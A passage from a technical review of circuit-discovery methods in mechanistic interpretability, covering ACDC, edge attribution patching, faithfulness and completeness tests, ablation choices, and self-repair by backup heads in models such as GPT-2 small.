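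Each direct connection is an edge. A component reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so it has an edge from each of them. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, of which 31,320 lead into the queries, keys and values of the 144 heads, 1,014 into the MLP layers and 157 into the final output. That is too many to examine by hand, so researchers have automated the search.

### ACDC: removing one edge at a time

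Automatic Circuit Discovery, or ACDC, is the search method of Conmy and colleagues. It starts with the whole model and works from the output back to the input. For each edge, it does the following:

1. Replace what the edge carries with its value from the counterfactual prompt.
2. Measure how far the model's predictions are now from those of the full model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
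3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

The remaining edges form the circuit, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand.

ACDC tests each edge in a model that has already lost others, so the order matters. If edges A and B form an OR, where either one is enough, and ACDC tests A first, it removes A because B is still there, and then has to keep B. Conmy and colleagues report that the order changed the result on one task. They also found that ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, and recovered them with the KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

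The main drawback is the amount of compute required. For each pair of prompts, ACDC needs about one run per edge, or more than 32,000 runs in GPT-2 small. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes longer.

### EAP and EAP-IG: estimating all the edges at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each patch without performing it. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, calculate the score of an edge from component u to component v as:

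EAP score = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

Here z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and counterfactual prompts, L is a loss such as the negative logit difference, and ∇_v L is the gradient of L with respect to v's input, measured on the clean prompt. Multiplying this gradient by the change in u's output gives the change in L that would follow if L changed linearly with v's input. One backward pass computes the gradients for every edge, so EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many edges there are. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest scores, usually ignoring the sign.

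EAP's estimate fails when the loss does not change linearly with the activation. Suppose that a head's output is a single number a, which is 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the counterfactual, and that the loss rises by 4a². Patching the head raises the loss by 4, but the slope at a = 0 is zero, so EAP gives the head a score of zero. KL divergence from the clean output always causes this problem, because it is at its minimum of zero on the clean run. Its gradient there is also zero, so EAP cannot use it.

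EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over m points between the two prompts:

EAP-IG score = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

In this formula, x and x′ are the embeddings of the clean and counterfactual prompts, and the model runs on mixtures of the two. If a changes linearly with the mixture, five points give slopes of 6.4, 4.8, 3.2, 1.6 and 0, which average 3.2, much closer to the true value of 4. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP, but still far less than ACDC.

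### How large the error is

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the results of actual patching on a task in which a small model completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and EAP tended to overestimate effects by about a factor of two. Even so, on two of three tasks, EAP matched the circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that selecting a circuit depends more on ranking the edges correctly than on the size of their scores. Syed and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard.

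Hanna and colleagues instead tested whether a circuit still performs its task when everything outside it is given counterfactual values. On the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, largely because EAP undervalued an essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which EAP-IG scored highly. On IOI, when both methods used the logit difference, their circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by actual patching soon exceeded 80%. EAP-IG's total error was hardly smaller than EAP's, so its advantage seems to come from ranking the top 50 or so edges more accurately.

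*When Attribution Patching Lies*, by Zhang and Wang (2026), traces the error to its source. They apply the same kind of estimate to whole components, and write the difference between the true effect and the estimate as:

error = ½ · δᵀHδ + smaller terms

The vector δ is the change in the component's activation, and the matrix H describes how the metric curves as that activation changes. Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the component, so a correction based only on the component itself does not work. Across 14 model-task combinations, the average error for the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. For IOI in GPT-2 small it was 18%, and averaging gradients at ten points, separately for each head, reduced it to 3%. But on a factual recall task in a 410-million-parameter model, the same averaging reduced the error only from 69% to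 64%.

Such errors can change which heads enter a circuit. Head 4.11, which helps the induction heads in the IOI circuit, ranks 7th in GPT-2 small by actual patching but 27th by the estimate. Zhang and Wang's correction calculates the curvature term with one extra backward pass and raises the head to 12th. The correction can overshoot when δ is large. For IOI in the 410-million-parameter model, it increased the error from 22% to 47%, and splitting the change into five steps reduced the error to 18%.

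### Comparing the methods on a common benchmark

In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), Mueller and colleagues compared circuit-finding methods on IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions, using four models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and averaged the gap between each circuit's performance and the full model's, so a score of 0 is perfect. They also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and scored how well each method identified that circuit's edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

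| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small (gap) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (gap) | Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (gap) | Known circuit (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Actual patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG performed best on average. The learned mask instead comes from training a weight for every edge so that as few edges as possible reproduce the model's behaviour. Actual patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small, given that its scores contain no approximation error. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts because it is slow, which may partly explain the poor results. They also point out that it tests each edge alone, and the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when thousands change together.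 The same problem arises with just two heads in the AND and OR circuits.

MIB also compared replacement activations. For IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP's gap was 0.03 with activations from counterfactual prompts, 0.29 with mean activations and 0.30 with constants optimised to minimise damage. This comparison favours counterfactual prompts because the final test also used them.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams improved on some of these results in a competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of four methods and reduced EAP-IG's gap on the colour questions in Qwen from 0.08 to 0.04. Another discarded edges whose EAP-IG scores changed sign between samples of prompts. This reduced the gap for IOI in Qwen from 0.02 to 0.01, but the gap on the colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.45, compared with 0.14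 for EAP-IG.

Newer methods address particular weaknesses of earlier ones. Relevance patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also uses, replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer, and needs only one backward pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that edge pruning, another method that learns a mask, finds circuits in GPT-2 with less than half the edges of equally faithful circuits from ACDC or EAP. Edge pruning has also been run on a model with 13 billion parameters. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes two methods that need no counterfactual prompts.

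Researchers can also combine a fast estimate with a slower test. Syed and colleagues ran EAP first and then ran ACDC on the edges EAP kept. This combination recovered the Python documentation circuit better than EAP alone. Running EAP first avoids most of the computation ACDC would otherwise need, but ACDC never tests the edges that EAP wrongly discards.

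## Whether a circuit is faithful, complete and minimal

Every search method returns a set of heads or edges, even if that set doesn't explain the behaviour, so researchers need to test the set as a whole. Most use some version of the three criteria that Wang and colleagues proposed for the IOI circuit. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it has no unnecessary parts.

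All three criteria use F(C), the average logit difference on IOI prompts when everything outside circuit C is mean-ablated. M is the full model, K is a set of circuit components, and the backslash means "without", so M \ K is the model with K ablated.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| should be large for at least one subset K that leaves v out.

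A complete circuit keeps behaving like the full model when researchers remove the same components from both. In a minimal circuit, removing any component changes the circuit's behavior, though the change may appear only after certain other components have been removed.

### What faithfulness cannot detect

Suppose an OR circuit has two heads, A and B, either of which alone produces a logit difference of 4, and a researcher has found only A. The full model and A alone both score 4, so the faithfulness gap is zero. The test cannot detect B because it ablates everything outside the proposed circuit, including B.

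The completeness test reveals that B is missing from the circuit. Removing K = {A} leaves the circuit empty, with a score of 0, while the model still has B and scores 4. If the researcher adds B to the circuit, the circuit and the model match for every choice of K.

The same example shows why the minimality test has such an odd form. Removing either head alone from the circuit {A, B} changes nothing, so a test that removed one component at a time would count both as unnecessary. If K = {B} is removed first, however, removing A takes the score from 4 to 0. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that search for mathematical formulas, uses the simpler test, removing each component in turn from the isolated circuit. That test will tend to fail a circuit for including redundant parts, even when the model really has them.

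*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several grades of minimality, the strictest being the smallest possible circuit. It uses neural network verification software to prove that a circuit meets them over whole continuous ranges of inputs and replacement values, which is much stronger than a test on sampled prompts. But if the only other requirement is faithfulness, the smallest circuit in the OR example is either A or B alone, so a circuit can be proven minimal and still omit half the mechanism.

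Search methods can have the same problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear estimates such as EAP's miss every OR edge when researchers corrupt activations in a clean run, because the gradient for A is zero while B is intact. Adding the edges found by restoring clean activations in a counterfactual run made EAP's circuits clearly more faithful but made little difference to ACDC's.

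### The IOI circuit's scores

Wang and colleagues report that their 26-head circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance, because its average logit difference differs by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56. They ablated only attention heads and left all the MLP layers running. When they ablated every MLP layer after the first in the full model, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the 26 heads do not perform the task by themselves.

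Testing completeness fully would mean trying every subset of the circuit, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. Incompleteness scores were small when they removed random subsets or a whole class of heads, such as all the name movers. They then searched greedily for bad cases, building the removed set K one head at a time and choosing each new head from ten random candidates to increase the incompleteness. This search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which means that after the same heads had been removed from both, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 87% of the original logit difference of 3.56.

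The sets do not show what the circuit is missing. One contains two name movers (9.6 and 9.9), two induction heads (5.5 and 5.8) and a head that attends to the previous token (2.2), and the others also mix different types of head. Wang and colleagues say they cannot easily interpret how the circuit is incomplete.

Every head passed the minimality test, with an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference, but the effects varied widely.

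| Head tested | Heads already removed (K) | Logit difference before | After removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (detects repeated names) | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| 5.5 (induction) | 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 2.12 | 0.97 |
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| 9.6 (name mover) | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 9.0 (backup name mover) | All other name movers, backups and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |

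Minimality is much easier to satisfy than completeness, because each head needs only one favourable K, which the researchers could choose. The formula also ignores the direction of the effect, so head 9.6 passes even though removing it raised the logit difference, whereas removing a name mover would be expected to lower it. Head 9.0 passes with a change of 0.04. Statistical tests, which later researchers ran on the same circuit, are needed to judge whether that is more than an arbitrary head would produce.

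The figures for the intact circuit's logit difference are also inconsistent. The minimality results start from 2.62, but a gap of 0.46 between the circuit and the model implies 3.10 if the circuit scores lower. The two tests evidently used different conditions, and 2.62 would be only 74% of the model's score.

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues tested a naive circuit that leaves out the backup name movers, the negative name movers and a few heads with less distinct attention patterns. They describe it as having 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, so it is more faithful than the circuit they propose, probably because it omits both some heads that raise the logit difference and some that lower it. However, when they removed the same random subsets or whole classes of heads from the model and the naive circuit, the model did much better, which shows that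 the naive circuit is incomplete. This is the main evidence for preferring the larger circuit. But under the greedy search, the two circuits have similarly large incompleteness scores.

### Simpler tests in later work

Later studies usually replace the search over subsets with a single test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) first puts the score on a common scale:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

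Here m is the performance measure and ∅ is the model with everything ablated, so a perfect circuit scores 1. To test completeness, researchers ablate the circuit and run only its complement. A perfect circuit then scores 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, this is the completeness test with K equal to the whole circuit. This test would detect that head B is missing, but not a failure that appears only when part of the circuit is removed, which is the kind the greedy search found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also tests completeness by running the complement alone, and measures minimality as the circuit's share of all the model's edges, though a small circuit can still contain edges it does not need.

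Even the single test of ablating the whole circuit can distinguish circuits that look equally faithful. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. On average, the circuits gave the correct word 1.01 times the probability that the full model gave it, and 14 of them gave it at least 0.95 times that probability. Ablating the circuit reduced the word's probability to a median of 12% of its original value, but in five cases more than 20% remained, which suggests that for some prompts the model has parallel routes to the same word.

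### Six choices in every faithfulness test

A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers isolate the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation experiment. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
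| Granularity | Whole layers, heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or finer units | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or complete paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, another prompt's activation, or noise | Mean over three-name prompts |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore clean activations in a counterfactual run | Damage a clean run |
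| Set ablated | The circuit, or its complement | The complement |

The last two choices together determine what a good result looks like. If researchers damage the circuit in a clean run, performance should collapse, and if they damage the complement, it should survive. Damaging the complement in a clean run and restoring the circuit's clean activations in a counterfactual run both test whether the circuit is enough, but they are not equivalent. Restored activations also influence later components outside the circuit, which can then help produce the answer. Replacing the complement's contributions with counterfactual values prevents this.

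### How the IOI score moved

Miller and colleagues reran the faithfulness test on the IOI circuit and varied these choices. They expressed the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, which makes the original result 87%.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from single three-name prompts instead of means | Lower (statistically significant for nodes, but not for edges) |
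| Ablate at every token position, whatever positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more three-name prompts to calculate the means | Higher |
| Test only prompts that mention the giver first, instead of the recipient | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as heads with particular connections between them, so edge ablation is the most relevant test of their claim. Ablating nodes leaves every connection among the 26 heads intact, including those outside the proposed mechanism. When Miller and colleagues ablated everything except the proposed edges, at the proposed positions, the median score was well over 100%. Such a score is also a failure of faithfulness, because the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Some of the omitted connections presumably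 weaken that preference.

Averaging the logit differences before computing the percentage recovered can give a different score from averaging each prompt's percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% by the first method. The percentages for the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, which gives the lower score on IOI.

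The example also shows that a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on either prompt. In Miller and colleagues' tests of the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes arise when the model's logit difference is close to zero, and the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* marks these scores as invalid. The broad spread remains after the extremes are removed, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

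### The ablation is part of the task

The scores of two other published circuits also depended on the test method. One is the Docstring circuit, found in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. Its edge-level version scored much better with mean ablation than with activations from other prompts. Its scores also fell sharply when Miller and colleagues kept its heads only at the token positions originally specified, so important computation seems to happen at other positions too.

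The Sports Players circuit is part of a 2.8-billion-parameter model that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with those from another prompt, accuracy was 0%. This is below the 33% expected from guessing because the other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, which pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues do not count this as a refutation, since the circuit's discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a full circuit.

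They argue that there is often no correct score, because the ablation helps to define what the circuit has to do. Their clearest case is a tiny transformer compiled from a program that reports what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, so the circuit does not need the edge under that ablation, but it does need the edge if the ablation replaces the value with zero, which removes the position information.

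ACDC did poorly on compiled transformers when it replaced activations with those from other prompts, because Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues redefined it as the edges needed under replacement from other prompts, ACDC recovered it perfectly, as did two other search methods that they had adapted to work on edges.

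For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the researcher wants to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that decision as given. The advice depends on which prompts are used to compute the mean, because averaging over ordinary web text would mostly remove the signal that a name comes next, while averaging over the three-name prompts would not.

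*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in models trained to have few connections, good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less complete and unsatisfying to examine. Activations patched in from a matched prompt still carry the information that prompt shares with the original, so a circuit can score well without the components that normally supply this information.

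Some findings are the same whichever values replace the ablated activations. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn to add an extra one from examples of addition in which every answer is one too high. Ablating the heads believed to add the extra one reduced the accuracy of the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised that of ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean, or an activation chosen separately for each prompt. This experiment ablated only a few heads, which disturbs the model much less than ablating everything outside a circuit.

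### Circuits defined by token position

The IOI circuit includes each head only at certain positions in the sentence. The heads that detect repetition are included only at the second "John", for instance, and the name movers only at the end. The circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Automatic methods such as ACDC and EAP usually ignore position, so they include an edge at every position or at none.

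*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) identifies two errors caused by summing an edge's scores across positions. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals zero and drops out of the circuit, although it matters greatly at both. An edge with a small effect at every position can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

To measure the cancellation, they ranked GPT-2 small's edges on IOI with EAP, once summing the signed scores across positions and once summing their absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made by the same method from different samples of prompts. A similar comparison for the second error gave 17.5% against 3.6%.

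Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections through which a head moves information between positions. To score one of these connections, it replaces a query, key or value with its counterfactual version, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient. On Greater-Than, the task in which GPT-2 small completes the dates of a war with a later year, PEAP's circuits were as faithful as EAP's with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction follows from the definition, because a circuit that ignores position must include an edge at every position to include it at one.

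Token positions are easy to compare when every prompt has the same length, but prompt lengths vary when one subject is "war", a single token, and another is "Black Plague", which takes more. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the starting year, and treat each span as one position. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose the spans and apply them to the prompts. Its spans worked about as well as human ones when it received information about which tokens most affected the model under study. Without that information, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span on the Greater-Than task, while the human version separated the first two digits from the last two. Small circuits based on Claude's grouping were less faithful.

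The spans have to appear in the same order in every prompt, which rules out much natural text. Choosing them adds a decision to the six that Miller and colleagues list, and there is no agreed way to make it. On IOI in Llama 3 8B, Claude's spans gave slightly more faithful circuits than the human spans, perhaps because the human spans reflect what researchers know about GPT-2 small.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

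If the score depends on the ablation, it may also rank circuits wrongly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by the KL divergence between its predictions and the model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured its behaviour, Q, as the share of its answers that match the intact model's, even when the model is wrong. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of answers that give a later year. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness has the lower Q.

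Four of the tasks had published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring, and predicting the letters of an acronym with GPT-2 small. Another ten came from InterpBench, a set of small models trained to contain known circuits.

Their first experiment used edited versions of known circuits rather than circuits found by a search method. They swapped between one component and 75% of each circuit for the same number of components from outside it, then compared the edited circuits with one another. The table gives the share of pairs that the faithfulness test misranked with each kind of replacement value.

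| Task | Other prompts | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than with zero ablation, the more faithful circuit had the lower Q in more than half of the pairs. In these misranked pairs, its Q was lower by an average of 25.5 percentage points. But zero ablation is not always the worst option. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with its edited versions, zero ablation misranked only 3.9% of pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

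These figures need careful interpretation. A circuit cannot run without some input from the rest of the model, and Geng and colleagues always supplied activations from other prompts when they measured Q, so Q does not measure the circuit in its normal surroundings. The 53.4% therefore shows that zero ablation and replacement from other prompts often rank circuits differently. If the ablation is part of the task, as Miller and colleagues argue, we should expect some differences, and they do not show which test is closer to the model's own mechanism. Geng and colleagues point out that a circuit can also match the model's answers without using the same mechanism. In support of Q, the known InterpBench circuits score 97% to 100%, and Q generally falls as more of a known circuit is replaced.

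Comparisons are fairest when both measures use activations from other prompts. Geng and colleagues made such comparisons for circuits found by real search methods. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (which learns a mask over the edges) 30 times on each task and compared circuits found by the same method. The results below are for the four tasks with published circuits.

| Method | Misranked, other prompts | Average loss in Q (points) | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero |
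|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Even with the same kind of replacement, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Changing the metric did not help, as the rate across the four methods combined was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with a difference in probabilities.

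Most of these mistakes were small. Of the 959 misranked pairs, half had a difference in Q of 0.67 points or less, and only 36 had a difference of at least five points. Each of the 100 test prompts ran with activations from three other prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for these comparisons, and chance probably accounts for some of the reversals. KL divergence also depends on the whole distribution of predictions, while Q depends only on the top answer, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. The results are stronger evidence against using a small difference in faithfulness to choose between two similar circuits than against using faithfulness to reject a bad one.

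Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. Replacing the complement's signals changes the inputs of the components that remain, which then compute under conditions they never meet in the intact model. A circuit can score well because it tolerates those conditions. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. In each, the difference in Q was at least half a point and faithfulness preferred the worse circuit on both sets of prompts. They then put some of the intact model's own signals back:

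1. They grouped the excluded connections by the component that receives them.
2. They restored the normal signals for a random 80% of the groups, then 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, with ten attempts at each level. Once a restoration had worked, they drew the next, smaller one from within it.
3. If faithfulness now preferred the circuit with the higher original Q, they repeated the same restoration on the other set of prompts.

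In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one restoration reversed the ranking on both sets. The rate was almost the same whether the original test had used activations from other prompts (49 of 50), means (23 of 25) or zeros (24 of 25). In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups, typically 17 connections into a single component, was enough to reverse the ranking.

The method had up to 50 chances to succeed in each case, but this does not explain most of the result, because counting only the first success at each level still leaves 95 cases. A more serious problem is that a ranking of two circuits can change only by reversing, and almost any large disturbance might reverse it. The researchers ran no matched random controls and did not report how often the same restorations would overturn initially correct rankings. The restored signals may also carry information that the circuit would not have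 computed, so Geng and colleagues propose restoration as a diagnosis, not a better faithfulness score.

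## Backup heads and misleading patches

Unfamiliar inputs to a model's components can distort tests of a single head as well as tests of a whole circuit. Removing a head that matters may change little because later components compensate for its absence. A patch may also change the answer through a route that the model does not use on ordinary text. Research on indirect object identification (IOI) has found both problems.

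### Heads that take over

Ablating all three name movers cut the logit difference by only 5%, so Wang and colleagues repeated path patching on the ablated model to find heads that now wrote the answer directly to the output. The eight strongest were the backup name movers. Four of them had already resembled name movers before the ablation. The other four had not favoured the right answer: two had attended equally to both names and copied both, one had mostly copied the first "John", and one had copied the second "John", apparently because it tracks the subjects of clauses.

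Anyone who judged the name movers by that 5% would have excluded the main source of the answer from the circuit. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

### Self-repair in other models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and rerun the later layers.

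If later layers only built on earlier ones, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was usually smaller. In the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes a later attention layer increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally suppressed the token that attention layers had promoted, also suppressed it less after the ablation. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

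Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Averaged over a million tokens, many heads in Pythia 1B showed partial self-repair, as did heads in later layers of other model families. The amount varied a lot between tokens, from almost no repair to overcompensation that improved the model's prediction.

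Some of this repair happens without any component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by S, a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and every remaining contribution grows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

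Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head contributes most, but they consider this only a rough guide. Rescaling affects the logit difference less because the difference is usually much smaller than the logit. For a logit difference of 3.56, a 2% rescaling adds 0.07.

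Neurons also make up for part of the effect lost when a head is removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron often made up for 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons that did this varied from prompt to prompt.

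### Why the repair happens

Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup heads may not exist to replace damaged heads. On ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes move names while the rest of the model is intact. They also began to do so on IOI when given the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda speculate that the first heads to do a task may also signal that it is done, and that later heads do the task if they don't receive that signal. They note that induction heads do not seem to have such backups.

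One finding suggests that some self-repair may come from adjustments that layers make all the time. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity between their outputs was about −0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

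Patrawala and colleagues varied how much of the earlier layer's output reached the next layer. Doubling it strengthened the reversal. Removing it made the similarity positive, most strongly in the early layers, so the next layer was partly supplying what was missing. They caution that removing a layer's whole output puts the model in an unnatural state and that a separate repair mechanism may be responsible. Adjacent layers in GPT-2 don't show the reversal, so it cannot explain that model's backup name movers.

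### Measuring a head that others can replace

One remedy is to measure a head's direct effect as well as its total effect. Researchers can calculate the direct effect from the head's output, or ablate the head while holding all later components and the final rescaling at their clean values. The backups then cannot respond, so the measurement captures the name movers' full contribution. But heads that act through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads, would seem to do almost nothing. Path patching avoids this problem because the chosen receiver can still respond.

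Direct effects can also overstate a head's importance. In the example with the neuron, the head's direct effect is 1, but its net contribution is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda doubt that such a head has a single "true effect". They recommend path patching, holding the rescaling fixed and avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most. They add that partial repair rarely hides the most important heads, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. Heads of borderline importance are more likely to be wrongly included in the circuit or left out.

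Another remedy is to ablate a head together with its possible replacements. These are hard to identify because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Wang and colleagues avoided searching through these combinations by ablating the heads they already knew about and checking which others took over.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* looks for OR relations by running a discovery method twice, once corrupting activations in a clean run and once restoring clean activations in a corrupted run. It classifies edges found only by the second search as OR edges, those found only by the first as AND edges, and those found by both as independent. This classification is reliable only if the two searches keep similar numbers of edges, because an independent edge that appears only in the larger circuit would be misclassified as an AND or OR edge.

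The study checked the AND, OR and independent edge labels on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two independent edges did much more damage than removing one. The OR edges typically connected backup paths for the same function.

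A backup head that stays inactive while the main head works is harder to find than a head in an ordinary OR relation. Its output on a clean prompt contains little of the answer, so copying that output into a corrupted run does little to restore the answer. Restoring the head's inputs could reveal it, as long as the main head remains disrupted.

### A patch that opens a new route

Researchers often want to know which part of an activation carries a piece of information, so they patch only one direction within it. Given a vector v of length 1, they replace what the target activation contains along v with what the source activation contains:

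patched h = target h + (v · source h − v · target h) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer by a route the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The network outputs its input, x, and only the third unit transmits it. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero. If the target input is 1 and the source input is 5, a successful patch should change the output from 1 to 5.

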